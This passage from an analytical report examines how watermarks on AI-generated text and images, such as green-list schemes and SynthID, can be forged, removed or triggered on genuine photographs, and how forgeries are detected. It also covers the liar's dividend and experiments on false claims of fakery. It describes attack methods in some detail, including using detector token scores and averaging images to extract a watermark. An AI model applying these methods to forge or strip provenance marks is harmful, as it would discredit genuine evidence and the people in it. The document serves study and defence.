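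They nevertheless reject the idea that designers can trade resistance to forgery for resistance to removal. An attacker who has learned the lists can subtract the bonus instead of adding it, which raised the removal rate for SelfHash from almost nothing to between 76% and 90%. Accepting more forgery therefore makes a watermark harder to remove only for people who haven't studied it. SUM was still the hardest to forge and the easiest to remove, so the results cast more doubt on the benefit of the trade-off than on the ranking of the schemes.

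A watermark based on meaning may do better on both counts. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) tested such a scheme against the 2024 attack. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector flagged only 2.5% of 200 forgeries, little more than chance would produce. In four tests with paraphrased text, it caught 31% to 73% of the watermarked texts at the same rate. According to the paper, the forgery result covers only one attack, which counts short word sequences and has no special method for recovering a rule based on meaning.

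Robustness also helps a forger, because a watermark that survives small edits will survive those that change what the marked text says.

### Forging with a detector's help

Providers usually keep text-watermark detectors private because a forger could use one to test each change to a text. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps a forger. They tried to add a watermark to each of 1,000 human-written answers to open-ended questions. The answers averaged about 220 tokens.

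One method used a language model to rewrite the whole answer. The other replaced 10% of the tokens with alternatives that a model generated for the same position. Each method had three levels of access to the detector: none, yes-or-no answers only, or the score of every token. The tests included a green-list watermark and a Gumbel-max watermark, each with a single key. The detectors had a target false-positive rate of 0.1%.

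| Watermark and method | No detector | Yes or no | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, full rewrite | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Green list, 10% of tokens replaced | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Gumbel-max, full rewrite | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Gumbel-max, 10% of tokens replaced | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

The first column covers random rewriting or editing, so it does not measure attacks that learn the watermark from a model's output. The other two columns show that token scores from the detector made forgery practical, while a yes-or-no verdict hardly helped. Publishing a single p-value for the whole text would be almost as risky as publishing token scores, because an attacker can change one token and see how the p-value changes.

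The green-list arithmetic explains the failure in the second row. A quarter of the vocabulary was green, so a 220-token answer would contain about 55 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.4. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires a z-score of about 3.1, or 75 green tokens. The attacker therefore needed to gain 20 green tokens from 22 replacements, and each replacement could also turn a neighboring green token red.

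Gumbel-max is easier to forge with a few edits because a single token's score has no upper limit. The key gives each candidate token a pseudorandom number r between 0 and 1, and each token in the finished text adds −log(1 − r) to the total score. A token with r = 0.5 adds 0.69, while one with r = 0.99 adds 4.6. An attacker who can see the scores can raise the whole text above the threshold by replacing a few of the lowest-scoring tokens with very high-scoring ones.

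After a full rewrite, a language model has chosen the words, so the forged watermark is misleading mainly about which company's model it was. The smaller edit keeps nine in ten of the author's tokens. Its 56.3% success rate is therefore the clearest evidence here that someone could cause a false positive by forging a watermark on human writing, provided that the detector reveals its token scores.

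### Telling forged marks from real ones

Forgers who learn from a model's output know some of the green lists much better than others, which can reveal the forgery. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* that a forger can favor green tokens only in contexts that appeared often enough to learn. A forged text should therefore contain more green tokens in common phrases than in rare ones. The real generator can derive every list from the key, so its text should not show that pattern.

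Their test gives each token two values, x and y. x is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red, while y measures how common the short sequence containing the token is in a large collection of web text. The test computes S, the correlation between x and y. If the two are independent, √T × S follows a standard normal distribution, where T is the number of tokens, and a value far from zero suggests forgery.

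Real watermarked text can break the independence assumption. Where only one word fits, the phrase is usually common and the watermark has little influence, so the color is close to random. The main version of the test corrects for this by giving the first 25 tokens of the suspect text to the provider's model and having it write a new continuation with a real watermark. It then compares the two correlations:

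Z = (S − S′) / √(1/T + 1/T′)

Here S′ and T′ are the correlation and length of the new text. With invented values of S = 0.12 and S′ = −0.03, two 500-token texts give Z = 2.4, which is not enough to conclude forgery at a 1% error rate. The same correlations in two 3,000-token texts give Z = 5.8, which is far more than enough.

A simpler version skips the new continuation and looks only at how common one earlier word is. It needs less computation but caught fewer forgeries, and its assumptions held only when the lists depended on three preceding tokens.

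Gloaguen and colleagues tried the main version of the test on forgeries from the 2024 attack and from an imitator, a model fine-tuned on watermarked text. The table shows how many forgeries the test caught while wrongly calling about 1% of real watermarks forged.

| Forgery | Preceding tokens used | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 attack | 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% |
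| 2024 attack | 2 | 16% | 37% | 91% |
| 2024 attack | 3 | 47% | 85% | 100% |
| Imitator | 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% |
| Imitator | 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% |

The longer samples were several texts joined together, each 50 to 400 tokens long. A company investigating a series of forged posts might have enough text from one source, but a student accused over a single 500-token essay probably would not, and the test would miss 38% to 84% of such forgeries.

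The test also assumes that the watermark is real unless there is evidence against it. A lack of such evidence means little for a short text, but an accuser could present it as confirmation. The student can't run the test independently either, because it requires the secret key, and the main version also requires the provider's model.

Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee of catching every forger. They suspect that an attacker could avoid leaving the pattern by choosing queries that fill gaps in the attacker's knowledge of the lists. The test also doesn't work if the key leaks, because the forger would then know the lists as well as the provider does.

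The newer attacks have not clearly overcome these tests. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues measure whether the watermark detector accepts a forgery and whether the meaning survives, but they do not run the tests for forgery. Their training does not reward hiding the telltale pattern, and a model trained on only 100 pairs may depend especially heavily on common phrases. However, all their texts were 500 tokens long, and Gloaguen and colleagues' tests would miss many forgeries at that length.

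Milis and colleagues propose a different check for providers that want to offer a public detector. The generator uses two secret keys and chooses one at random for each token. The public detector reads only the first key's signal, while the provider can read both. A forger who relies on the public detector will strengthen the first signal and leave the second unchanged, so the provider compares the two:

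D = S_public − S_private

If nobody has tampered with a text, each token's contribution to D is as likely to be positive as negative. The provider can therefore flip the signs at random thousands of times and count how often the total is at least as high as the real one. If that happens in 4 of 9,999 trials, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (1 + 9,999) = 0.0005, and the provider would classify the text as forged at a threshold of 0.001.

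Their strongest forgery fooled the watermark detector on almost all the human-written answers, but this check caught most of the forgeries. It can work on a single text because the provider built the comparison into the watermark. However, the check looks for misuse of the public detector, so it may miss someone who learned the watermark from the model's output. That person would see both signals mixed together and might reproduce them about equally, which would keep D close to zero.

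### Forging image watermarks

To forge an image watermark such as SynthID, an attacker has to work out the pattern in the pixels and apply it to a photograph. One approach is to average many marked images. If each image is y = x + w, where x is the picture and w is a watermark that stays the same, then

average(y) = average(x) + w

The images blur together as their number grows, but the watermark remains. Blank images make the watermark easier to isolate because they contain little else.

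An attacker with only one marked image could run noise-removal software on it, subtract the result from the original and add the difference to a photograph. This difference is a rougher estimate of the watermark, because the software also removes some real detail. Both methods work best when the watermark changes little from one picture to the next. SynthID's encoder can adjust the pattern to the picture, so the decoder may not detect a pattern taken from a blank square and added to a street scene.

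In April 2026 a software developer using the name Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID by averaging. The developer said the method could strip SynthID from generated images or insert it into other works (Weatherbed, 2026, *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*). The developer published the code on GitHub and an explanation on Medium.

The developer started with 200 plain black or white images from Google's Gemini, increased their contrast and saturation, reduced the noise and averaged the patterns that appeared. The developer then treated the average as a set of overlapping waves and measured the strength and position of each wave in each color channel. Finally, the developer looked for the same waves in other marked images and partly subtracted them.

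These steps are for removing a watermark, and the report's example shows a picture before and after partial removal. Adding the waves to an unmarked photograph would be the obvious way to attempt a forgery, but the report doesn't test whether Google's detector would accept the result. The developer said that even the removal method could, at best, make the decoder fail without completely deleting the watermark.

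Google spokesperson Myriam Khan said, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." Khan was denying reliable removal, not that the tool sometimes defeats the detector, and she did not mention insertion. Weatherbed's article presents Google as rejecting the developer's claims more generally, but the only other sentence it quotes from the company calls SynthID "robust" and "effective". Weatherbed had not tried the tool, and concluded that it did not appear to let unskilled people add or remove the watermark.

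The insertion claim is therefore unproven, and the quoted denial does not address it. A fairly simple test would be to add the pattern to a varied set of photographs that have no SynthID mark, submit the originals and the altered copies to Google's detector, and count how many altered copies it flags. Google's detection site is now public, so the test requires no special access.

A successful forgery could have serious consequences, because people already use SynthID to settle public disputes. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell that spread amid speculation about his health. The watermark survived screenshots and sharing across several platforms, and helped to expose the image as a fake. If someone put the same mark on a real photograph, it could survive just as well, and viewers would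 have the same reason to conclude that the photograph was fake.

Google might be able to use the hidden message in a SynthID watermark to investigate a forgery. If the forger copied the pattern accurately enough to include the message, the message could point to the account or deployment that produced the source images. A rough copy might trigger the detector without preserving the message.

An attacker may not need to forge the watermark. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes it as identifying content that Google's AI has generated or edited, so an attacker could have Google's own tool edit a genuine photograph.

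## Genuine material passed through an AI tool

A news photographer posts a picture of a police officer hitting a protester. An attacker who wants people to doubt it downloads a copy and uses a generative image editor to erase some litter at the edge of the frame. The tool adds its watermark and signs a record stating that AI changed part of the picture, and both are accurate. The attacker posts the edited copy and invites people to check it. A detector finds the watermark and labels the picture "made or edited" with AI, and some viewers conclude that the officer never hit the protester.

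This takes much less skill than forging a watermark. Tests for forged watermarks can't expose it either, because the watermark is real.

### The "Authentic Faked as AI" scenario

Young and colleagues call this attack "Authentic Faked as AI" and break it into six steps:

1. The attacker gives an authentic camera image to a generative AI tool.
2. Using a feature such as "fill" or "erase", the attacker makes a subtle edit of no importance.
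3. The tool signs the new file with a C2PA manifest, which accurately states that AI modified part of the image.
4. Someone checks the file with a validator, which is software that reads watermarks, manifests or both.
5. The validator displays a result.
6. The viewer decides what to make of the picture.

The outcome depends on steps 4 and 5. A basic validator reads only the watermark and reports that the image is synthetic, AI-generated or modified. A better one also reads the manifest, shows a thumbnail of the original and marks the edited region.

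| What the viewer wants to know | Watermark alone | Watermark and full record |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI tool process the picture? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the tool invent the scene or edit an existing picture? | Unclear | It edited an existing picture |
| Which part changed? | Unclear | The marked region |
| What did the picture look like before? | Unclear | The thumbnail shows it |

With the full record, a viewer of the police photograph would see the officer and the protester in both versions, and a marked patch of pavement where the litter used to be. Young and colleagues prefer showing this record to having software judge whether an edit matters. They distinguish minor touch-ups from material changes, such as removing a person or swapping a face, but acknowledge that the line is hard to draw in practice.

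The scenario is an illustration, and Young and colleagues left to later work detailed studies of how people read such displays, so it is uncertain how many viewers would look at the thumbnail before deciding that "AI" means "fake". The thumbnail also shows only what the attacker gave the tool. A skeptic could claim that this earlier picture was AI-generated too, and rebutting that would require evidence from the camera.

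### What "made or edited" can mean

According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for the Gemini chatbot, a SynthID detection means that Google's models created or edited "all or part" of an image or video. That covers both an invented scene and a real one with a retouched corner. The flag on the police photograph is correct under that definition. It misleads only if people take it to mean that a machine made the scene, which is what the attacker wants.

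A detector that gives the same result in both cases can't help a viewer tell them apart. In terms of the odds that a picture is invented rather than retouched,

odds after a flag = odds before × P(flag | invented) / P(flag | retouched)

If the detector flags both kinds equally often, the last fraction is 1 and the flag leaves the odds unchanged. If 90 of 100 watermarked pictures are wholly generated and ten are retouched photographs, a viewer who assumes that every flagged picture is wholly generated will be right 90 times and has little reason to drop the assumption. The attacker exploits this assumption by supplying a retouched photograph.

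When Google launched the Pixel 9 Pro, it put SynthID watermarks on images that Gemini made from scratch but not on photographs that users altered with its generative AI. PetaPixel's *Google to Digitally Watermark AI-Adjusted Images in Magic Editor* (2025) reports that Google then extended the watermark to photographs edited with Magic Editor, its generative photo-editing feature. This made deceptive edits easier to detect, but a real photograph could now carry the same mark as an image generated from scratch.

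Google's descriptions don't always mention editing. The summary of Kohli's announcement describes the public SynthID Detector as a way to identify whether content "was created using Google AI" or its partners' tools. The sample result on Google DeepMind's page has the fuller wording, "created or edited with Google AI". Someone who read only the first description could easily take a detection as proof that AI created the picture.

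Leaving small edits unmarked wouldn't solve the problem, because a small edit can reverse a picture's meaning. In January 2026 the White House posted an image of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene, in which she looked composed (The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes both versions). The tears had been added to an image of a real arrest. If an image like that carried a watermark, a viewer who checked it would get the same "all or part" result as for a photo with litter erased.

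Laws also group AI-generated content with AI-altered content. As Young and colleagues summarize it, the EU's AI Act requires providers to make synthetic content detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The version of California's AI Transparency Act they describe requires large platforms, from January 2027, to disclose records that reliably show AI "generated or substantially altered" a file. The word "substantially" ought to exclude a photo in which AI only erased some litter, but a platform with only a watermark to go on can't tell how much of the picture changed.

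### How small the edit can be

An attacker wants an edit that is too small to matter but large enough to trigger the detector. According to Google's help page, minor alterations may not carry a detectable watermark, and "likely too small an edit" is one reason for an unclear result, so erasing one piece of litter might not be enough to trigger detection.

This is a weak obstacle because the attacker can check the copy before posting it and try a larger edit if the first one fails. Gemini allows about ten image checks a day, which is enough for this attack, though far too few for the pixel-by-pixel searches that some attacks need. A larger edit, such as asking the tool to adjust the lighting across the whole frame, would alter many more pixels without changing the events shown.

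### When only the watermark survives

The fuller display works only if the validator can recover the manifest, so the attacker has a strong incentive to remove it. A screenshot taken after step 3 drops the manifest but usually keeps the watermark.

In Young and colleagues' scheme for high-confidence validation, a validator can use the watermark to find a stored copy of the manifest, but a screenshot won't match the file that the tool signed. They advise against showing such uncertain results to the public, so the attacker would have no AI label to point to. They also want social media platforms to preserve the details of edits and let users download the complete manifest.

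If a file still carries a manifest, Gemini can also show the public its edit history, whether AI was involved and which company signed the information. But Gemini doesn't support manifests stored separately from the file. Google also tells people who check a screenshot to crop it tightly, so it evidently expects them to submit copies that have lost their manifests. For those copies, a viewer learns only that Google's AI made or edited all or part of the image.

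For video, Gemini also identifies the parts of a clip where it found a watermark, although the watermark may not run through all of each part. If an attacker used AI to alter two seconds of a genuine one-minute recording, the result might show viewers roughly where the change was. The help page doesn't describe a similar breakdown for still images.

The photographer can point out that the version posted first has no watermark, which is useful evidence. But Google acknowledges that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations, so an accuser could claim that the photographer's copy is also AI-made and has lost its mark.

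### Adding a paraphrase to the provider's log

The attack on a provider's log from Sadasivan and colleagues, in which a teacher has a chatbot paraphrase a student's essay, works in a similar way. A log-based detector compares a submitted text x with each stored output y:

flag x if the highest sim(x, y) ≥ t

Here sim measures similarity of meaning and t is the threshold. As an invented example, suppose t is 0.75 and the stored text closest to the essay scores 0.40. The teacher's request then adds a paraphrase that scores 0.90 to the stored texts, so the detector flags the essay.

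Raising the threshold enough to fix this would defeat the detector's purpose. Krishna and colleagues designed the search to catch people who reword a chatbot's answer, so it has to match a text with its paraphrase. The match looks the same whether the student reworded the chatbot's text or the chatbot reworded the student's. Sadasivan and colleagues argue more generally that making a detector harder to evade tends to increase false accusations.

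This attack never failed in their experiments, and they consider it easier than forging a watermark. The same detector was much less reliable at catching evasion, and its accuracy fell from 100% to below 60% when they paraphrased machine-written passages several times.

Dates might clear the student, because the teacher can only paraphrase an essay that already exists, so the log entry will usually be later than the submission. If the provider also stored requests, its records would contain the student's whole essay and the account that sent it. But this means keeping more of what users write, and Sadasivan and colleagues warn that storing conversations could cause serious privacy problems.

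The same thing can happen by accident. A student might ask a chatbot for a clearer version of a draft, dislike the result and hand in the original. The log would contain a close match that is older than the submission, so the student would appear to have copied it. Only the stored request would show that the student's version came first.

### Accidents and errors in 2026

Several public disputes in 2026 involved similar confusion, but none of the accounts shows that anyone used an AI tool to get a genuine picture flagged.

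On 29 April John Swinney, Scotland's first minister, and his Scottish National Party (SNP) posted a photograph of supporters standing below a digital billboard. The writing on some signs looked distorted, some faces were blurry and a few bodies seemed to merge. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* reports that at least two dozen social media users questioned the picture and whether AI had made it. Agency photographs of the event showed a very similar scene, with legible signs and a darker billboard. The party said it had made a quick edit because sunlight obscured the billboard, and that the people were "100% real". It did not answer directly when asked whether it had used AI.

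People raised the doubts after looking at the picture, without using a detector, and the party had no motive to discredit its own photograph. But the case shows that a well-meant edit can change more than intended. The party wanted to improve the billboard, but the signs and faces apparently changed too. If a generative tool was responsible, a record that marked only the billboard as edited would have misled viewers. A thumbnail of the original would have let them see the other changes.

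Gemini gave inconsistent answers about the White House image. On 22 January The Intercept uploaded the image, a cropped copy and Noem's version, and asked about SynthID. Gemini replied that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the first two, and that Noem's version appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story on that basis. When its reporters repeated the check hours later, Gemini called the altered image an authentic photograph and didn't mention SynthID. In a third test, it cited SynthID and said the image was not made with Google's AI. Google said its staff could not reproduce the first result, but it did not explain why the answers differed.

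The flagged picture had been altered. Comparison with Noem's version shows the alteration, Levy Armstrong's lawyer said that she had not been crying, and the White House did not dispute it. It is unclear whether Google's AI made the change. If it did not, the first answer was a false detection, and the same error could affect an unaltered photograph.

Tests in July by Schenk, a co-founder of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, did produce false positives on genuine files. He had Gemini create a picture of a robot and took a photograph of a person with a phone. He also made a short video of each. In each of four chats, he uploaded one file and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then did the same with its real or AI-made counterpart. Gemini repeated its first answer every time, so it reported the real photograph as watermarked when he uploaded it after the robot picture. On 16 July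 Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the fault, and the site's testing appeared to confirm this.

While the fault lasted, anyone who knew about it could have used it to discredit a photograph by uploading an AI-generated image first and the photograph second, then sharing a screenshot of the second answer. Schenk reports no such case. The fault doesn't obviously explain The Intercept's experience, because Gemini's first reply there gave different verdicts on files from the same conversation.

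Schenk suspected that the trouble came from building the detector into a chatbot. Google's standalone site runs the detector without one. Google began testing the site with journalists and media professionals in 2025 and launched it publicly on 7 October. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, called the launch a full release.

Opening the site also changed who interprets the results. Young and colleagues suggest that journalists and civil society groups are less likely to rely too heavily on an uncertain result, because they can treat it as one part of a wider investigation. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn't show last weekend's Unite the Kingdom march* is an example. Some people claimed that a crowd picture showed a march on 16 May, and others that it showed a Shakira concert on 2 May. The picture carried a SynthID watermark, so Google's tools had either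 made or edited it. But Full Fact found that it had been online since at least February, which disproves both claims whether the crowd was real or invented.

Two weeks after the public release, Full Fact reported that Google's detector had flagged the five politicians' images. Its headline was suitably cautious in calling them "apparently real". The detector may have been wrong, but Google's AI may also have edited some of the pictures without the politicians knowing, for instance if an assistant had retouched them. Young and colleagues note that some photo apps apply AI touch-ups automatically, and users may not realize it. In that case, the politicians' denials would be sincere but mistaken, and the pictures could still be genuine photographs with accurate labels.

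Google's update to the tool makes it more likely that the detector was wrong about at least some of the images, but doesn't prove it, since an update could also change the wording of the results or how strong a signal the site requires. An attack seems unlikely, because the politicians shared these images themselves and an opponent would have had to alter the files beforehand.

The original camera files would be better evidence than the posted copies. If the detector flags the originals too, the likely causes are an error in the detector or AI processing inside the phone. If it flags only the posted copies, someone or some app probably added the watermark after capture.

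## Discrediting people and evidence

A flag on a genuine photograph does no harm by itself. It matters only if people believe it and the photographer can't answer in time. The argument that attackers can use false flags to discredit someone has four steps:

1. An attacker makes a genuine artifact fail a detector.
2. An audience or institution treats the flag as evidence that the artifact is fake.
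3. The target can't rebut the flag before people act on it.
4. The target, or whatever the artifact shows, loses credibility.

Attackers can get some detectors to flag a genuine picture as fake, and with a bad enough detector they don't need to alter the picture at all. In the audit by Blachez and colleagues, ScamAI flagged 40% of real war photographs and 80% of heavily edited ones. If 5% of the pictures in circulation were fakes of that kind, a flag from ScamAI would raise the chance that a picture was fake from 5% to only about 10%. The audit was small, so this figure is rough. But ScamAI's website advertises "industry-leading accuracy", and a viewer who trusts that claim will give the flag far too much weight.

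### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector's flags become less reliable when attackers alter genuine files. Suppose that 5% of submitted files are synthetic, and that the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of unaltered genuine files. Suppose it also flags 98% of the genuine files that attackers have altered, the rate that invisible characters achieved against one text detector. The table shows the results for 10,000 files, of which 500 are synthetic and 9,500 are genuine.

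| Genuine files that attackers have altered | Synthetic files flagged | Genuine files flagged | Chance that a flagged file is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| A tenth | 450 | about 1,017 | 31% |
| All | 450 | 9,310 | 4.6% |

The general formula is

P(synthetic | flag) = πt / [πt + (1 − π)((1 − a)f + ah)]

Here π is the share of files that are synthetic, t is the true-positive rate, and f is the false-positive rate on unaltered genuine files. a is the share of genuine files that attackers have altered, and h is the share of those altered files that the detector flags. With the numbers above, a flagged file is as likely to be genuine as synthetic once attackers have altered about 3.9% of genuine files. If they have altered all of them, a flag makes a file very slightly more likely to be genuine than it was before the test, because the detector flags altered genuine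 files more often than synthetic ones.

The relevant figure is the share of genuine pictures that attackers have altered among files like the one in dispute. That share could reach a tenth even though the worldwide share does not, because attackers have much more reason to alter a picture of a war crime than a picture of someone's holiday. Disputed pictures are also more likely to be synthetic in the first place, which makes a flag more reliable. If 30% of disputed pictures are synthetic and attackers have altered a tenth of the genuine ones, a flagged picture still has a 78% chance of being synthetic.

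In practice, viewers rarely know either share. Those who have never heard of induced false positives will treat a as zero and trust the flag too much, while those who know about them may ignore flags altogether.

That second reaction harms honest uses of detection. If a newspaper catches a real forgery and publishes the detector's result, the forger can claim that an enemy tampered with a genuine picture to get it flagged. This excuse becomes more believable as such tampering becomes better known, even if it remains rare.

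### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a liar gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. They expected this benefit to grow as campaigns taught the public about deepfakes, because people warned to doubt recordings may doubt real ones too.

Viewers can come to doubt a genuine recording without anyone lying to them about it, especially if it shows something unwelcome. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, uses the term "perceived AI deepfake" for genuine material that people reject because they assume it might be fake.

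Someone who denies that a genuine video of them is real can cite a detector's induced false positive as apparently independent evidence, instead of relying on their word alone. A stranger can also post the detector's result, so the person in the video may never have to deny anything.

But inducing a flag is riskier for the accuser than a bare denial, because the altered file can be examined and may still contain the changes that caused the flag. Chesney and Citron describe a similar tactic, in which an accused person produces a doctored recording that seems to contradict the accusation. They call this "a high-risk strategy", though less so if nobody involved has the technical skill to expose it.

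The spread of signed provenance records could also make unsigned recordings easier to dismiss. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) treat the liar's dividend as a question of probability in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In one exercise, readers assume that 20% of recordings are fake and a detector is 90% accurate, then calculate how common signing must become before an unsigned recording that passes the detector is more likely to be fake than genuine.

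The simplest way to work this out is to assume that fakes never carry a valid signature and that the detector is equally accurate on both kinds of recording. If a share c of genuine recordings is signed, the two possibilities are equally likely when

0.8 × (1 − c) × 0.9 = 0.2 × 0.1

This gives a c of about 97%. Without the detector, the tipping point is only 75%. A witness with an old phone could therefore lose credibility just because other people had started signing their recordings.

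### Experiments on crying fake

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians gain from calling true stories fake. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four politicians, none still in office, made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what to believe, and another blamed political opponents. A control group saw no response.

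Participants then rated their willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much, in standard deviations, each claim raised the combined rating in the two experiments that used both text and video. Political psychologists conventionally treat 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
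|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

Among participants who read the story in 2021, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with between 32% and 34% of those who saw a claim of misinformation. Claims that blamed opponents for a written story raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among the politician's own party and 0.17 among the other party.

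A politician who calls a story misinformation may gain support without convincing people that it is false. In the earlier experiments, support rose with no clear change in belief, although the questions about belief were vaguer than in the last experiment. In that one, 44% of the control group believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a claim of misinformation.

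It is also uncertain how much the mention of fakes contributes. A separate experiment compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the claim than after the apology. It was also 0.06 higher than after the plain denial, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Politicians may therefore benefit mostly from the denial itself.

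Claims that a video was fake failed in three of four tests, but the tests are old. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022. AI video has improved greatly since then, so such claims are probably more believable now.

A later experiment did find that politicians benefited from falsely calling a real video fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words. Participants then read either an apology from the politician or the politician's false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, they rated the two politicians 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. Participants who read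 the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the clip had been manipulated.

This is a large difference, but an apology confirms the misconduct, so it is a weak comparison. The experiment had no group that saw the clip without a response, so it can't rule out that the apology hurt the politicians more than the lie helped them. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that belief that the clip was manipulated accounted for 0.20 points of the 1.22-point advantage, or about a sixth.

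In both studies, the accused politician made the claim. An induced false positive is closer to a verdict from an outsider. Hameleers and Marquart (2023) tested the effect of such a verdict in the Netherlands in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*. Their 788 participants watched a real video of Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, promoting the European Green Deal. Some then read a fabricated fact-check that called the video a deepfake, and others read one that said it contained inaccurate claims.

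Both false fact-checks made the video less credible, by similar amounts. In a pretest with 108 people, average credibility on a seven-point scale was 4.37 with no fact-check, 3.84 after the video was called inaccurate and 3.78 after it was called a deepfake. Participants in the main experiment found the deepfake charge less believable than the charge of inaccuracy, yet it reduced the video's credibility as much. An accusation can apparently make people suspicious even if they don't fully accept it. Neither charge changed participants' support for the Green Deal, so discrediting a piece of evidence may not change opinions on the issue it concerns.

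In the main experiment, two groups differed significantly in how credible they found the video even though they had seen the same material up to that point, so chance differences between groups may explain part of the reported effects.

Labels on images have weaker effects. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports a survey in which 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judged the claims in 24 social media posts. Participants tended to treat an "AI-Generated" label as a sign that the claim was false, even when the claim was true. The effect was modest. For false claims with AI-generated images, people correctly rejected 84.9% with a label and 82.1% without one.

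One group also saw AI labels on human-made images, which is the situation an attacker wants to create. The wrong labels shifted judgments in the expected direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. Each person saw only four such images, so the test could easily have missed a small effect. The survey asked whether the post's claim was true, and a person can believe a claim while distrusting its illustration. A false label probably matters more when the image is the only evidence for the claim.

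None of these experiments compared a denial alone with the same denial backed by a detector's result. Audiences respond to false claims of fakery, including those that seem to come from an independent checker, but no one has yet measured how much an induced false positive adds to the effect.

### Whether the target can answer in time

Chesney and Citron describe a fake whose victim was well placed to respond. In 2018 Emma González, a survivor of a school shooting in Florida, appeared in a video tearing up a shooting target. Someone altered the image to show her tearing up the US Constitution. Fact-checkers exposed the fakes quickly because the original was already in wide circulation, journalists were paying close attention and the fakes were poor, but many people still believed them.

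An attack that gets a real clip flagged as AI-generated does little damage if hundreds of people filmed the event, because the other clips confirm what happened. Participants in focus groups for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* made this point, but it doesn't hold for a recording by a lone witness. Half of the participants worried more about unlabeled AI images than about wrongly labeled real ones. One group also worried that false labels on historic photographs could make people question events such as the Holocaust.

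A correction often reaches fewer people than the original accusation. Chesney and Citron cite an analysis of 126,000 news stories shared on Twitter, in which false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than accurate ones. They also cite a study in which Facebook users who had read fake news almost never read a fact-check that might have corrected it.

Hameleers and Marquart found that the false fact-checks still reduced the video's credibility three days later. In other groups, participants saw the fact-check only three days after the video, and it worked at least as well. An attacker therefore doesn't have to act as soon as a recording appears. However, nobody in the experiment saw a rebuttal before giving their final ratings, so the results don't show how much a prompt correction would restore the video's credibility.

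Some decisions can't wait even three days. An editor who drops a story may lose the chance to publish it, but a court or university can usually delay its decision, which gives the accused time to find the original file, signed or not.

### Cases involving genuine images

People have repeatedly used detector errors against genuine images, but in the best-known cases nobody has shown that an attacker caused the error.

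In October 2023 the Israeli government published a photograph that it said showed the burned body of a baby killed in the Hamas attack. Social media users ran it through the detector AI or Not, which labeled it AI-generated, and shared the result as proof that Israel had fabricated the photograph. Hany Farid, an image-forensics specialist who had helped demonstrate early attacks on deepfake detectors, told the news site 404 Media that he saw no sign of AI generation. There was no evidence that anyone had altered the photograph to trigger the detector.

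The detector error that marked Benjamin Netanyahu's café video as machine-made during the 2026 war with Iran appears to have been accidental. The anti-Israel and pro-Iran accounts that cited it didn't have to tamper with anything, because anyone who uploaded the clip would get the same error.

Blachez and colleagues present the café video as one example of a wider practice during the war, in which people cited detectors to cast doubt on authentic images and legitimate reporting. They didn't find tampering behind it.

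In other disputes, people made the accusation without a detector. In March 2022, an authentic video of Vladimir Putin had a glitch as his hand moved towards a microphone. Hameleers and Marquart recount that supporters of Ukraine took this as a sign of a deepfake and called Putin a hologram. In Gabon, according to Schiff and colleagues, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped to provoke a failed military coup. An attacker whose audience is already suspicious may therefore gain little from making a detector flag genuine material.

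The lack of proven cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. To prove one, an investigator would need the altered file, a clean original and some sign of intent. Most people who share a detector's result post only a screenshot, which doesn't show which copy of the file they tested.

### Accusations against students and writers

A student accused of using AI usually faces an instructor who has a detector's score and no particular reason to suspect an attack. Schnell works through what a detector's flag means, using a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. The table shows the result for 10,000 essays.

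| Share of essays that are AI-generated | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Chance that a flagged essay is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
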